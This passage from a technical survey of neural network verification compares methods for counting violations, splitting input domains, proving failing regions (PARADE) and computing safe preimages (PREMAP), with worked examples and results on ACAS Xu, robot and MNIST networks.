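Exact counting is slow even for tiny networks. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs and hidden layers of the same size, it did not finish within 24 hours. The verifier used dates from 2018, and current tools answer single queries much faster, so the same counts would probably take less time today. But a faster verifier doesn't reduce the number of boxes on the boundary, each of which needs further splitting.

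There is also a theoretical reason to expect difficulty. Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete. Solving a #P-complete problem means counting solutions, whereas solving an NP-complete problem only means deciding whether one exists. Counting is at least as hard, since the count shows whether there are any solutions, and it can be much harder. If every clause in a logic puzzle offers two alternatives instead of three, a computer can find a solution quickly, but counting all the solutions is still #P-complete.

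The proof reuses the translation by Katz and colleagues that turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a network. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input. An algorithm that could quickly count violations for any network could therefore also count the solutions of any 3-SAT puzzle, and of every other problem in the same class. Like NP-completeness, this result concerns the worst case, and counting may be much easier for particular networks.

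### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

Boxes are easy to describe, but they often fit a ReLU network poorly because a ReLU usually switches on along a surface that is not parallel to any axis. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives an example in which splitting on inputs never finishes even though the property is true. The network takes two inputs, x and y, between 0 and 1 and computes x + ReLU(y − x), which is the larger of the two. The property requires the output to be at most 1.

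Linear bounds over the whole square give an upper limit of 1.5. For a square box with side s in the corner at (1, 1), the limit is 1 + s/2, so splitting the box brings it closer to 1 but never to 1. The difficulty arises because the property holds with no margin at that corner, where the ReLU also switches. There is no boundary between safe and failing inputs, since no input fails. One cut along the line y = x solves the problem, because the output is exactly x on one side and y on the other.

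In the running example, one such cut along x1 + x2 = 1 fixes the state of the only ReLU, and a second along x1 + x2 = 1.5 exactly separates the safe inputs from the failing ones. These two slanted cuts give the correct proportions of 87.5% safe and 12.5% failing, which boxes can only approach.

A neuron in a later layer may switch on or off along a bent surface that no single flat cut can follow. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, instead uses linear lower and upper bounds on the neuron's pre-activation. These bounds divide a region into at most three parts: one where the neuron is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and a strip in between where the bounds don't determine its state.

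On the ACAS Xu networks, Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, an older tool that splits only on inputs. DCut needed fewer parts in about 94% of cases. In one case, it finished with 64 proved parts, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster in only about 12% of cases, because it must solve a set of linear optimisation problems for every cut.

For a single verdict, the faster tool is the better choice. For a region report, the number of regions also matters, because somebody has to store and use them, and a list of 64 is far more manageable than one of 33,000. However, slanted regions are harder to interpret. An engineer can read a box as a range of distances and speeds, while a slanted face is a condition on a weighted sum of all the inputs. The volume of a box is the product of its sides, but calculating the exact volume of a region with many slanted faces takes a great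 deal of computation as the number of inputs grows.

Verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons rather than pixels, because narrowing the range of one pixel out of thousands hardly tightens the bounds. The regions they verify are then defined by combinations of neuron states, which are difficult to turn into a readable description of the inputs.

### Discarding safe inputs without a split

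A tool can also shrink a region before splitting it. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) do this by working backwards from the unsafe outputs. Their tool describes a box of inputs as a centre plus factors, each ranging from −1 to 1. It describes the possible outputs with the same factors and adds new ones to cover the error from approximating each ReLU. Since the inputs and outputs share factors, the tool can translate a condition on the outputs into a condition on the inputs. The space of the factors is called the latent space, and the sets of inputs and outputs are its "shadows".

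In the example square, let x1 = 0.5 + 0.5a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5b. The argument of the ReLU is then (a + b)/2. Enclosing the ReLU between two parallel lines adds an error factor c, and the output becomes 0.25 × (1 − a − b − c). A violation requires a + b + c > 1. Because c is at most 1, it also requires a + b > 0, or equivalently x1 + x2 > 1. This single calculation proves the property on the half of the square where x1 + x2 ≤ 1, whereas interval bounds over the whole square proved nothing.

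To save memory, however, the tool keeps only the smallest box around the remaining inputs, which here is the whole square. The method becomes useful after one cut at x1 = 0.5. In the right half, the first pass shows that every failing input has x2 greater than 0.25, so the tool can discard the strip below. The bounds are tighter over the smaller box, so the next two passes raise this limit to 0.375 and then 0.4375. Further passes bring it ever closer to 0.5, all without another split.

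Koller and colleagues found that this refinement reduced the average number of parts per ACAS Xu query from 1,611 to 652, but the average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. On a benchmark with only two inputs, the average time almost doubled. The refinement saved time on larger inputs. On a set of networks for aircraft maintenance, the average fell from 8.6 to 0.1 seconds.

The method therefore speeds up verification least on the small networks where region reports are most practical. It could still improve the reports, because every discarded strip is a verified region. The current tool doesn't keep these strips, and like Charon it stops at the first counterexample.

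### Counterexamples to a simplified network

Despite its similar name, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement usually refers to something other than dividing the input space. In software verification, it means checking a simplified model of a program first and adding detail only where necessary. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to neural networks. The tool merges neurons to obtain a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output always stays below some limit, so does the original's.

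The original network may still be safe when the smaller merged network exceeds the limit. In the paper's example, a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, and its output is 34x for positive x. Merging the two neurons changes the output to 70x. The property requires the output to be at most 800 when x is between 20 and 21. At x = 20, the merged network violates this property by returning 1,400, but the original returns only 680. Such a counterexample is called spurious, and the tool uses it to choose which merged neurons to separate before trying again. It does not use the counterexample to divide the input space.

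Cohen and colleagues reduce such false alarms by also adjusting the property. In the example, the merged network's output exceeds the original's by 36x, which is at least 720 on this range. If the original exceeded 800, the merged network would exceed 1,520. It never goes above 1,470, which proves the property without separating any neurons.

VERAPAK tests each counterexample on the original network, so none can be spurious in this sense. The two methods could be combined by using a tool that simplifies the network as the verifier for individual boxes.

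### How far to trust the splitting

Davis and colleagues used Dafny to prove that a model of VERAPAK's splitting procedure does not lose boxes or make them overlap. Cutting each of M inputs into d slices produces exactly d^M boxes, which all lie inside the original, overlap only along their faces, and have volumes that add up to the original's. The model is about 400 lines long, most of which exist only to help the proof, and Dafny checks it in just over two minutes.

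The proof that the loop ends covers the worst case, in which the verifier never verifies a box and the attack never finds a counterexample. Each box has a budget of remaining splits, and every split gives the new boxes a smaller budget, so the loop must eventually stop. This doesn't guarantee that the loop will classify every box, since a run that leaves the whole domain undecided would also satisfy the theorem.

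The proof assumes that the external verifier is sound, that the attack returns only points inside the box it was given, and that a sorting function from the Python library NumPy ranks the inputs correctly by width. If the verifier wrongly marks a box as safe, VERAPAK will include that error in its report.

To check the Python code, the team ran 100,000 random test cases for each function and found no violations of the conditions from the proof. This is good evidence against serious bugs, but to allow for rounding, the tests accepted relative errors of up to one in ten thousand. They could miss a very thin gap between two neighbouring boxes, and an input in such a gap would belong to no region in the report.

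## What it means for a region to fail

A tool may call a region "unsafe" because it has found one failing input there, or because it has proved that every input there fails. Papers on verification use the word for both, and sometimes for the failing input itself. Mixing these meanings can double the reported failure rate on the example square, and the error can be far larger when a network has more input dimensions.

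### One failing input or a box full of them

| Finding | On the example square | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | (1, 1) | The property is false | How many other inputs fail |
| Falsified region | The upper right quarter | At least one input in the region fails | Whether the rest of the region is safe |
| Wholly violating region | The box where both inputs are above 0.75 | Every input in the region fails | What happens outside the region |

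After the first split of the square, the tool has verified three of the four quarters and found the counterexample (1, 1) in the last. If it counts that whole quarter as unsafe, it reports that 25% of inputs fail, but the true figure is 12.5%. Before the split, the same rule would have counted the whole square as unsafe and reported 100%.

Finer splitting reduces the error. If the tool counts every box that contains a failure, the reported share falls to 18.75% after two rounds, 15.6% after three and 12.9% after six. If it counts only boxes in which every point fails, the share rises from 6.25% to 9.4% and then 12.1% over the same rounds. The true rate lies between the two figures, and either one alone partly reflects how long the tool ran, so a report should give both.

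The gap grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a network has n inputs between 0 and 1 and fails when their sum exceeds n − 0.5. All the failures lie in a corner box with sides of 0.5, but they fill 1/n! of it. That is half the box with two inputs, as in the example, and 1/120 with five. The largest box containing only failures has sides of 0.5/n, and with five inputs it holds less than 4% of the failures. Depending on which box a tool reports as unsafe, it can overstate the five-input failure rate by a factor of 120 or understate it by a factor of about 26.

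Falsified and wholly violating regions also have different uses. If a tool has verified everything outside a falsified region, all the failures must be inside it. A system that rejects every input from that region will prevent every failure, but it will also reject safe inputs. A wholly violating region gives a minimum failure rate. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), a region used for retraining only has to cover the violations, because the method checks each sampled input before using it.

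Some tools compute an outer bound, which encloses any unsafe inputs that exist but may contain none. The shrinking boxes of Koller and colleagues are an example.

### One label with two definitions

Davis and colleagues define "unsafe" in two ways in their paper on VERAPAK. In the background section, a region is unsafe if it "contains at least one adversarial point". A later section lists the guarantees VERAPAK needs from an external verifier. The verifier returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the region is safe, and may also return a failing input. Under the "Complete Unsafety" condition, a confidence of 0 means that every input in the region violates the property.

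The Dafny model of VERAPAK labels a region UNSAFE if the confidence is 0 or if the verifier has found a valid counterexample, and UNKNOWN if the confidence lies strictly between 0 and 1. The upper right quarter of the example square qualifies for both labels. It is UNSAFE because it contains the counterexample (1, 1), and UNKNOWN because half of it is safe, so the verifier can return neither 0 nor 1.

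If the verifier is sound, SAFE means that every input in the region satisfies the property. A confidence of 0 means that every input fails. UNSAFE on its own means only that at least one input fails, so the total area of the UNSAFE regions does not measure the violation rate.

The ambiguity doesn't affect the theorems that Davis and colleagues proved, because the loop stops splitting a region after either finding and the boxes fit together whatever their labels. It does affect the report a user receives. On the example square, VERAPAK could mark three of the quarters SAFE and the fourth UNSAFE, then stop because its queue is empty. The report would show nothing as undecided, although half of the "unsafe" quarter is safe.

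Corsi and colleagues also describe their tool ProVe in two ways. In one passage, it adds up the subdomains that contain violating inputs. In another, it measures the percentage of the domain that unsafe inputs cover. ProVe keeps splitting boxes it cannot classify until they reach a chosen precision, so the two figures should be close if the precision is fine enough.

Tools could avoid the problem by labeling regions that contain a counterexample separately from regions where every input violates the property, and by storing the counterexample with each falsified region. To prove that a region is wholly violating, a tool can use the verifier to check whether any input in it satisfies the property, as exact counting does. It can often show that a region is not wholly violating without the verifier, by running a few random inputs through the network, since one safe input is enough.

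### Proving that every input in a region fails

Most attacks on neural networks produce single failing inputs. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, turn such inputs into a region where a verifier can prove that every input fails. "Robust" here describes the attack, which still works when the input changes slightly. Their method, PARADE, does this by shrinking a box that is initially too large:

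1. It attacks the network many times and fits a box around the failing inputs. In the experiments on pixel brightness, it used 5,000 of them.
2. It computes a linear lower bound on the margin by which the wrong label beats every other label.
3. If this bound is never negative in the box, every input there gets the wrong label, and the method stops.
4. Otherwise, it moves the sides of the box inward until the lowest value of the bound is closer to zero, while keeping the box as large as possible. It then returns to step 2.

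In the example, the shrinking can start from the upper right quarter. The ReLU is on throughout this quarter, so the output falls short of the requirement by x1 + x2 − 1.5. This margin is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), where it is −0.5. Raising the lower limit of both inputs to 0.625 brings the lowest margin to −0.25, and raising them to 0.75 brings it to zero. The final box contains half of the failing triangle, and its only safe input is the corner (0.75, 0.75).

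In this example, PARADE could have moved the sides to 0.75 in one step without losing anything, because the bound is exact. In a deep network, the bound is loose over a large box and tightens as the box shrinks. Cutting until the first bound reaches zero would guarantee a proof, but it would discard failing inputs that could have stayed in the region under a later, tighter bound. Smaller steps take longer and usually give better results. In one experiment, they increased the number of proved regions from 25 to 44, while the average time rose from about four and a half minutes to almost fifteen.

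Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE on five image classifiers, using 194 pairs of an image and a wrong label for which the attack had succeeded. They counted a region as a success if it contained more than 1,000 failing images. PARADE succeeded on 193 pairs, while a simpler method that moves every side inward by the same amount succeeded on 141.

For the largest classifier, with about 62,000 neurons, the median region contained around 10⁵⁷³ failing images, which is few compared with the number of possible images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each could take only two values, there would already be about 10⁹²⁵ images, so the region allows fewer than two values per number on average. Counts like this don't show what share of the possible changes to an image would fool the classifier.

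The method also works for changes such as rotation, scaling and shearing, where the box has only three or four dimensions. It proved regions in 356 of 392 cases. A baseline that split the starting box more finely but didn't shrink it succeeded in 33.

A proof is much stronger evidence than sampling that a whole region fails. For one classifier and one set of transformations, Dimitrov and colleagues used an existing sampling-based method to find 24 regions in which, on average, 95.5% of the sampled inputs failed. They then examined a box with sides a tenth as long in the corner of each region closest to the original image, where an attack needs the smallest change. In 14 of these boxes, fewer than half of the samples failed, and in nine of them none did. In three dimensions, such a box makes up only 0.1% of the region, so the region's overall failure rate can be high even if nothing in the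 box fails.

PARADE cannot show where the failures end, because it looks for one large box and proves nothing about the inputs outside it. It also needs a verifier that can handle the network, which Dimitrov and colleagues name as the main obstacle to using PARADE on larger networks and images.

### Finding every failing region

For a ReLU network, one counterexample can reveal the exact shape of the failing area around it. Running the network on the counterexample shows which ReLUs are on. The inputs that turn on exactly the same ReLUs form a polytope in which the network is linear, so the failing part of it is easy to calculate. In the example, fixing the only ReLU in its state at (1, 1) gives the whole failing triangle.

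A larger network can have failures in many such polytopes. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran et al., 2020) traces unsafe outputs back through the linear pieces to find every input that leads to a violation. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi et al., 2021) uses quick approximations to discard pieces that cannot contain a violation. This made the search about five times faster.

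Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, applied this idea to networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Their property comes from a mathematical model of safe flight, so a proof covers the whole encounter, not just one piece of advice. For an intruder in level flight, they proved two of the eight networks safe, leaving aside "clear of conflict" advice. For the other six, they listed every region with a counterexample:

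| Previous advice | Time to first counterexample | Time for full search | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | 2 minutes | 5.5 hours | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | 5 minutes | 5.2 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | 22 minutes | 4.9 hours | 11,323 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | 32 minutes | 4.5 hours | 7,846 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | 58 minutes | 4.1 hours | 5,360 |
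| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | 83 minutes | 3.7 hours | 5,259 |

A full search took hours even when the first counterexample appeared within minutes. The number of regions is a poor measure of how often a network fails, because the regions can differ greatly in size.

The flight property involves curved boundaries, so the tool first replaces them with straight ones and then checks whether each suspicious region contains at least one true counterexample to the exact property. A region that does is falsified, but it may also contain safe inputs. For one of the two safe networks, the straight boundaries produced only false alarms, and the exact check removed all of them.

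### How serious a violation is

Even a region where every input violates the property may contain only mild violations. In the example, the output must be at least 0, and it falls to −0.5 at (1, 1). If an engineer can tolerate outputs down to −0.25, the violations are serious only where x1 + x2 is greater than 1.75. Serious violations cover 3.125% of the square, and mild ones cover another 9.375%.

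The output hierarchies of Marzari and colleagues extend this idea to networks that choose between several outputs. The verifier computes an interval for each output and discards every output whose upper limit is below another's lower limit. The network can only choose from those that remain. If all of these belong to an acceptable group, the proof is complete.

In one example from Marzari and colleagues, a network has five outputs, of which 2, 3 and 5 are safe, 1 is tolerable and 4 is unacceptable. When the third input ranges from 0.8 to 1, the network can only choose output 2 or 5. When the range widens to between 0 and 1, it can also choose output 1. One pass of interval arithmetic proves that it still never chooses output 4, because output 4 never rises above −0.5 and output 2 never falls below 3.5. Marzari and colleagues then divided the inputs in this wider range into regions and found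 that the network chooses output 1 for only a small part of them.

Another test used a simulated robot that follows a person and must not collide with them. When the person walks towards it, the safe response is to move straight back quickly, while moving back slowly and turning is tolerable. In this situation, a bright patch on the camera image or slight noise led to tolerable behaviour, but blacking out pixels to imitate a broken sensor led to unsafe behaviour. An ordinary verifier would have reported the same violation in all three cases.

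In another experiment, they verified a classifier on 50 small photographs, allowing each colour value to change by up to 2/255 and each proof to take up to 100 seconds:

| Errors tolerated | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| Within narrow groups, such as mammals | 36 | 6 | 8 |
| Within animals or within vehicles | 45 | 1 | 4 |

Most of the violations are therefore confusions between similar classes. The broader groups also reduced timeouts, because the verifier no longer had to determine which class within a group the network would choose.

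The results depend heavily on how the analyst forms the groups. In the hierarchy for the photographs, horses count both as mammals and as land vehicles, so mistaking a horse for a car is a tolerable error. The groups also treat errors in both directions alike. Mistaking a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign delays a driver by a few seconds, but the opposite mistake can cause a crash. Marzari and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could stop whenever the network reports either sign, but the error is tolerable only if the vehicle does this.

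### Small failing areas and large ones

The size of a failing area matters for some defences. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and uses the label that the network gives most often. If only a tiny area around an input fails, most of the noisy copies fall outside it, and the most common label is still correct. A larger failing area is more likely to change the result because it contains more of the copies. Dimitrov and colleagues measured how far they could move from a failing input before the smoothed classifier might stop giving the wrong label. For inputs at the centre of PARADE's regions, this distance was on average about two to six times as large as for inputs from ordinary attacks.

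Without such a defence, a very small failing area can still cause accidents. Corsi and colleagues trained agents to move across a grid without hitting obstacles and tested each for about 120,000 moves without a collision. ProVe nevertheless found that between 0.05% and 0.09% of the domain was unsafe. If the test moves had been spread evenly over the domain, even the lower rate would have produced about 60 collisions, so the agents evidently reached the failing areas very rarely in ordinary runs. When the team started them near the violating inputs, they collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of runs.

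The effect was larger for robots that navigate without a map. Their collision rate rose from 1–2% in ordinary tests to 17–23% near the violating inputs. Anything that regularly brings a robot into these situations, such as a different building layout, could make it much less safe than it was in ordinary tests.

Testing can also miss large failing areas. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in random wind. The network performed very well on average, but verification showed it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely winds could make it fail.

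The size of an area also doesn't measure the harm that a single failure can do. Teuber and colleagues found an encounter in which a collision avoidance network first gave the pilot an instruction to climb and then one to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Six seconds later, the two aircraft came dangerously close, although they could have avoided each other.

Developers also cannot assume that another network for the same task will fail in the same places. Corsi and colleagues took the violating inputs of one navigation robot and started four others, trained the same way from different random seeds, near them. These four collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as in ordinary tests.

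## Regions proved safe at every point

Tools that split the domain into boxes find verified regions along the way. Other tools look for these regions directly by working back from the safe outputs to the inputs that produce them. The regions found this way can have slanted faces, so a few can replace hundreds of boxes.

### Inner and outer approximations

The preimage of the safe outputs is the set of all safe inputs in the domain. For the example network, f(x1, x2) = 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), it is the part of the square where x1 + x2 is at most 1.5, which has an area of 0.875.

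For larger networks, tools usually compute an approximation instead of the exact preimage. An inner approximation lies inside the preimage, so every input in it is safe, but it may miss other safe inputs. An outer approximation contains the whole preimage, so it misses no safe input but may include failing ones. In the example, the left half of the square is an inner approximation, and the whole square is a very crude outer one.

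| Set that the tool computes | An input inside it | An input outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner approximation of the safe inputs | Safe | Unknown |
| Outer approximation of the safe inputs | Unknown | Fails |
| Outer approximation of the unsafe inputs | Unknown | Safe |

An outer approximation of the safe inputs cannot prove that any given input is safe, because it may also contain unsafe inputs. For example, the whole square contains every safe input, but it also contains the counterexample (1, 1).

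An outer approximation of the unsafe inputs can certify safety, because everything outside it is safe. The strips that Koller and colleagues discard while shrinking a box are safe for this reason. The guarantee is as strong as that of an inner approximation, but the safe region can have notches and holes that make it harder to store and measure than a list of polytopes. Suppose a network chooses between four options and the first is correct. An input fails if any of the other three options scores higher, so the tool needs a separate outer bound for each, and the safe region is everything outside all three bounds.

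### Exact preimages

An exact method can go through the linear pieces of a ReLU network one by one, as the searches for every failing region do, and keep the safe part of each piece. Matoba and Fleuret did this in 2020 for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* describes the exact problem as #P-hard, so its difficulty is comparable to that of counting violations.

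The exact method is slow even for tiny networks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it took 53 minutes on average for a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons. They report that it cannot handle controllers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

### How PREMAP builds its regions

PREMAP, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, computes an inner approximation in five steps:

1. It computes a linear lower bound on the network's output over the whole domain.
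2. It keeps the part of the domain where this bound already satisfies the property. This part is a polytope, and every input in it is safe.
3. It adjusts the bound to make the polytope as large as possible.
4. It finds the region where the polytope misses the most safe inputs, cuts that region in two, and repeats the first three steps on each piece.
5. It stops when the polytopes cover a target share of the preimage or it reaches a limit on the number of cuts. It then returns the polytopes from all the pieces.

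The first step bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, as CROWN does. The range of the ReLU's input z determines the upper line, but the lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. PREMAP propagates these bounds back through the network to get a linear function of the network's inputs that never exceeds the true output.

In the second step, PREMAP keeps the region where this function is at least 0, whereas an ordinary verifier uses only the function's lowest value. On the example square, the bound 0.5 − (x1 + x2)/2 falls to −0.5, but it is at least 0 on the triangle where x1 + x2 ≤ 1. PREMAP therefore verifies half of the square without cutting it.

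If a property has several conditions, each gives a linear constraint, and the polytope is the part of the region that satisfies all of them. In the parking example from Zhang and colleagues, the score for the first lot must be at least as high as each of the other three. The comparison with the second lot gives the constraint −4.12·x1 + x2 + 2.98 ≥ 0. The first lot is the unit square, and along its lower edge, where x2 = 0, this constraint holds only where x1 is below about 0.72. The rest of the edge may well be safe, but the initial bound is too loose to prove it.

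The third step adjusts the slopes α to enlarge the polytope, whereas ordinary verifiers adjust them to improve the bound at its worst point. Calculating the exact volume for every candidate slope would take too long, so PREMAP draws random points from the region and checks how many lie in the polytope. A plain count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for an optimiser. PREMAP therefore gives each point a score that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the point moves from well outside the polytope to well inside, and changes the slopes to raise the total. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if the optimisation finds poor slopes, the polytope is smaller than it could be but still safe.

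The slopes do not affect the inner approximation in the running example, because the network subtracts its only ReLU, so a lower bound on the output uses only the upper line. They do affect the outer approximation, which PREMAP computes from an upper bound on the output. This bound is 0.5 − α(x1 + x2 − 1). With α = 0.5, it is at least 0 everywhere in the square, so the approximation excludes nothing. With α = 1, it is at least 0 exactly where x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5, which is the true preimage.

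### The example square in three polytopes

The triangle from the first pass has an area of 0.5. Its preimage coverage, the share of truly safe inputs it contains, is 0.5/0.875, or 57%. PREMAP then cuts the square at x1 = 0.5 and computes new bounds for each half.

In the right half, x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, so z = x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.5 and 1. The upper line for the ReLU is now (z + 0.5)/1.5, which gives

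f ≥ 0.5 − (x1 + x2 − 0.5)/1.5.

The right-hand side is at least 0 when x1 + x2 ≤ 1.25. Within the box, this condition defines a polytope with corners at (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.75) and an area of 0.25. In the left half, the same calculation gives f ≥ 0.5 − (x1 + x2)/3, which is never negative there, so PREMAP verifies the whole half.

The left half has no more safe inputs to find, so PREMAP cuts the right half next, comparing a cut along each input. Cutting at x1 = 0.75 would give polytopes with a total area of about 0.30, and cutting at x2 = 0.5 would give 0.375, so PREMAP cuts at x2 = 0.5. In the upper right quarter, the ReLU is always on and the bound is exact.

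| Cuts so far | Polytopes | Verified share of the square | Preimage coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 57.1% |
| x1 = 0.5 | 2 | 75% | 85.7% |
| x1 = 0.5, then x2 = 0.5 in the right half | 3 | 87.5% | 100% |

Interval bounds on boxes never reached 87.5% and left 256 boxes undecided after nine rounds of splitting. PREMAP reaches 87.5% with two cuts because its regions can follow the diagonal boundary. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, the boundary usually has many faces and the bounds are rarely exact, so three polytopes would not be enough.

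Early in a run, the polytopes are often empty whichever input PREMAP cuts, so choosing the cut by volume alone works badly. The published version of PREMAP therefore uses the smooth score from the third step, which also rewards a cut that brings the bound closer to admitting some inputs. This reduced the number of polytopes by 44% on average across three control tasks.

PREMAP can also split on a ReLU instead of an input, and in the example a single ReLU split gives the exact preimage as two polytopes. Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting on inputs when the network has few of them, since one input split often fixes the state of several ReLUs. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, input splitting needed 3 polytopes, while ReLU splitting needed 106.

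Because the polytopes don't overlap, their volumes add up to the total verified volume. PREMAP compares this total with a required share p to check a quantitative property. With p = 0.85, the example passes after the second cut. With p = 0.9, input splitting ends in "unknown", because the method cannot establish that further cuts would find nothing more. ReLU splitting can return "false" once it has fixed the state of every ReLU, since the polytopes then equal the preimage. An outer approximation, which contains every safe input, could settle such cases sooner, because the property is false if that set covers less than 90% of the domain.

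### Results on small networks

Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with the exact method on the parking network and on VCAS, a system of nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. PREMAP's target was 90% preimage coverage. The figures are averages.

| Task | Method | Polytopes | Time | Preimage coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Exact | 13 | 3,175 seconds | 100% |
| Parking | PREMAP | 4 | 1.1 seconds | 94.5% |
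| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 6,363 seconds | 100% |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 10.8 seconds | 90.8% |

PREMAP was thus about 2,800 times faster on the first task and 590 times faster on the second, but it missed 5.5% and 9.2% of the safe inputs, respectively. A list of 15 polytopes is much easier to store and check than one of 131.

Larger controllers need more polytopes. One network with eight inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons steers an aircraft towards a position near a lead aircraft. PREMAP needed 211 polytopes and three minutes to capture 75% of the safe inputs in a narrow range of positions, and 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes for a range three times as wide. The number of polytopes also rises steeply for this network as the target share of safe inputs approaches 100%.

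In one test, a controller for the pole on a cart violated its property. The verifier α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds and returned only that verdict, while PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to return two polytopes that cover 94.9% of the safe inputs. Reporting regions took no longer than reporting a verdict here, though the test used a single small network.

### Results on images of digits

Zhang and colleagues also applied PREMAP to a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and has six hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The domain contains every image that differs from a given one by at most a set amount in each pixel. PREMAP split on ReLUs and stopped once it had captured 75% of the safe images.

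| Largest change per pixel | Polytopes | Time | Preimage coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 3 seconds | 100% |
| 0.07 | 40 | 29 seconds | 75.6% |
| 0.08 | 290 | 218 seconds | 75.1% |
| 0.09 | 563 | 366 seconds | 75.1% |

An image has 784 pixels, so raising the limit from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the domain's volume by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or roughly 10⁵². Even so, 40 polytopes can cover three quarters of the safe part.

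These results depend on an improvement that Zhang and colleagues made to the method after its first version. When PREMAP splits on a ReLU, one side contains only inputs for which z ≤ 0. On that side, adding βz to a lower bound, for any β ≥ 0, cannot raise the bound, so it remains valid. The extra term can cancel others as PREMAP carries the bound back towards the inputs, which often makes the final polytope larger. PREMAP chooses β together with the slopes. At a change of 0.09, the first version stopped with 733 polytopes that covered only 16.5% of the safe images.

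PREMAP has more trouble with patches, where an attacker can change a few pixels to any value. For a 3 × 3 patch in the centre of the image, one polytope gave full coverage, but for a 4 × 4 patch, 678 polytopes covered only 43%. In a corner, seven polytopes covered 86% for a 7 × 7 patch, while 954 covered 21% for an 8 × 7 patch. In both cases, seven extra pixels turned an easy problem into one that PREMAP could not solve within its limit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that central pixels are harder because they influence the output more and leave more ReLUs uncertain.

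### What PREMAP proves and what it estimates

| Part of the result | Basis |
|---|---|
| Every input in a polytope is safe | Proof |
| The polytopes do not overlap | Construction |
| The volume of the polytopes | Random points, or exact calculation when there are few inputs |
| The volume of the preimage | Random points |
| Preimage coverage | Ratio of the two volumes, so an estimate |

An unlucky sample can lead PREMAP to make a poor cut, but it cannot cause a polytope to include a failing input. By contrast, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe (the latter from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025)) accept regions that are safe only with high probability.

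The claim that PREMAP soundly checks a required share p is weaker. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) presented the first version of the method in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, where they state that volumes estimated from random points "cannot provide a sound guarantee" for this check. Their algorithm therefore calculates the exact volume whenever the estimate reaches p, and returns "true" only if the exact volume also reaches p. The algorithm in the later journal paper omits this step and returns "true" as soon as the estimate reaches p. Zhang and colleagues still present it as sound, but their proof assumes that the algorithm has compared the exact volume with p. The theorem therefore holds for the 2023 algorithm but not for the later one as printed.

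The journal paper argues that sampling doesn't affect PREMAP's guarantees because PREMAP uses the estimates only to decide which region to split. That is true of the polytopes, but PREMAP also uses an estimate in the final comparison with p.

In the running example with p = 0.88, the property is false because only 87.5% of the square is safe. Yet if PREMAP had found all the safe inputs and estimated their area from 1,000 random points, the estimate would reach 88% about a third of the time, and the test would wrongly accept the property. A tool that repeats the test after every cut and stops at the first success has even more chances to be wrong.

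This is a practical concern for two of the three quantitative properties in the journal paper. The required share was 90%, and the reported share was 90.0% for both the pole on a cart and the moon lander. The share for VCAS was slightly higher, at 90.8%. For networks with only four to eight inputs, restoring the exact calculation from the 2023 version should often be feasible. *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification methods, uses an exact volume in its worked example. Computing exact volumes is infeasible for images with hundreds of pixels.

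A coverage of 100% also doesn't prove the property if it is estimated by sampling. On one digit image with a permitted change of 0.04, α,β-CROWN stopped without an answer after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that cover 100% of the domain "up to sampling error", meaning that no sampled point fell outside them. A small gap could remain, and it could contain a counterexample. To prove the property, a tool would have to show that the polytopes leave no gap.

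### INVPROP

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), by Kotha and colleagues, introduced INVPROP, which computes outer approximations. Its main idea is to use the condition on the output to tighten the bounds inside the network.

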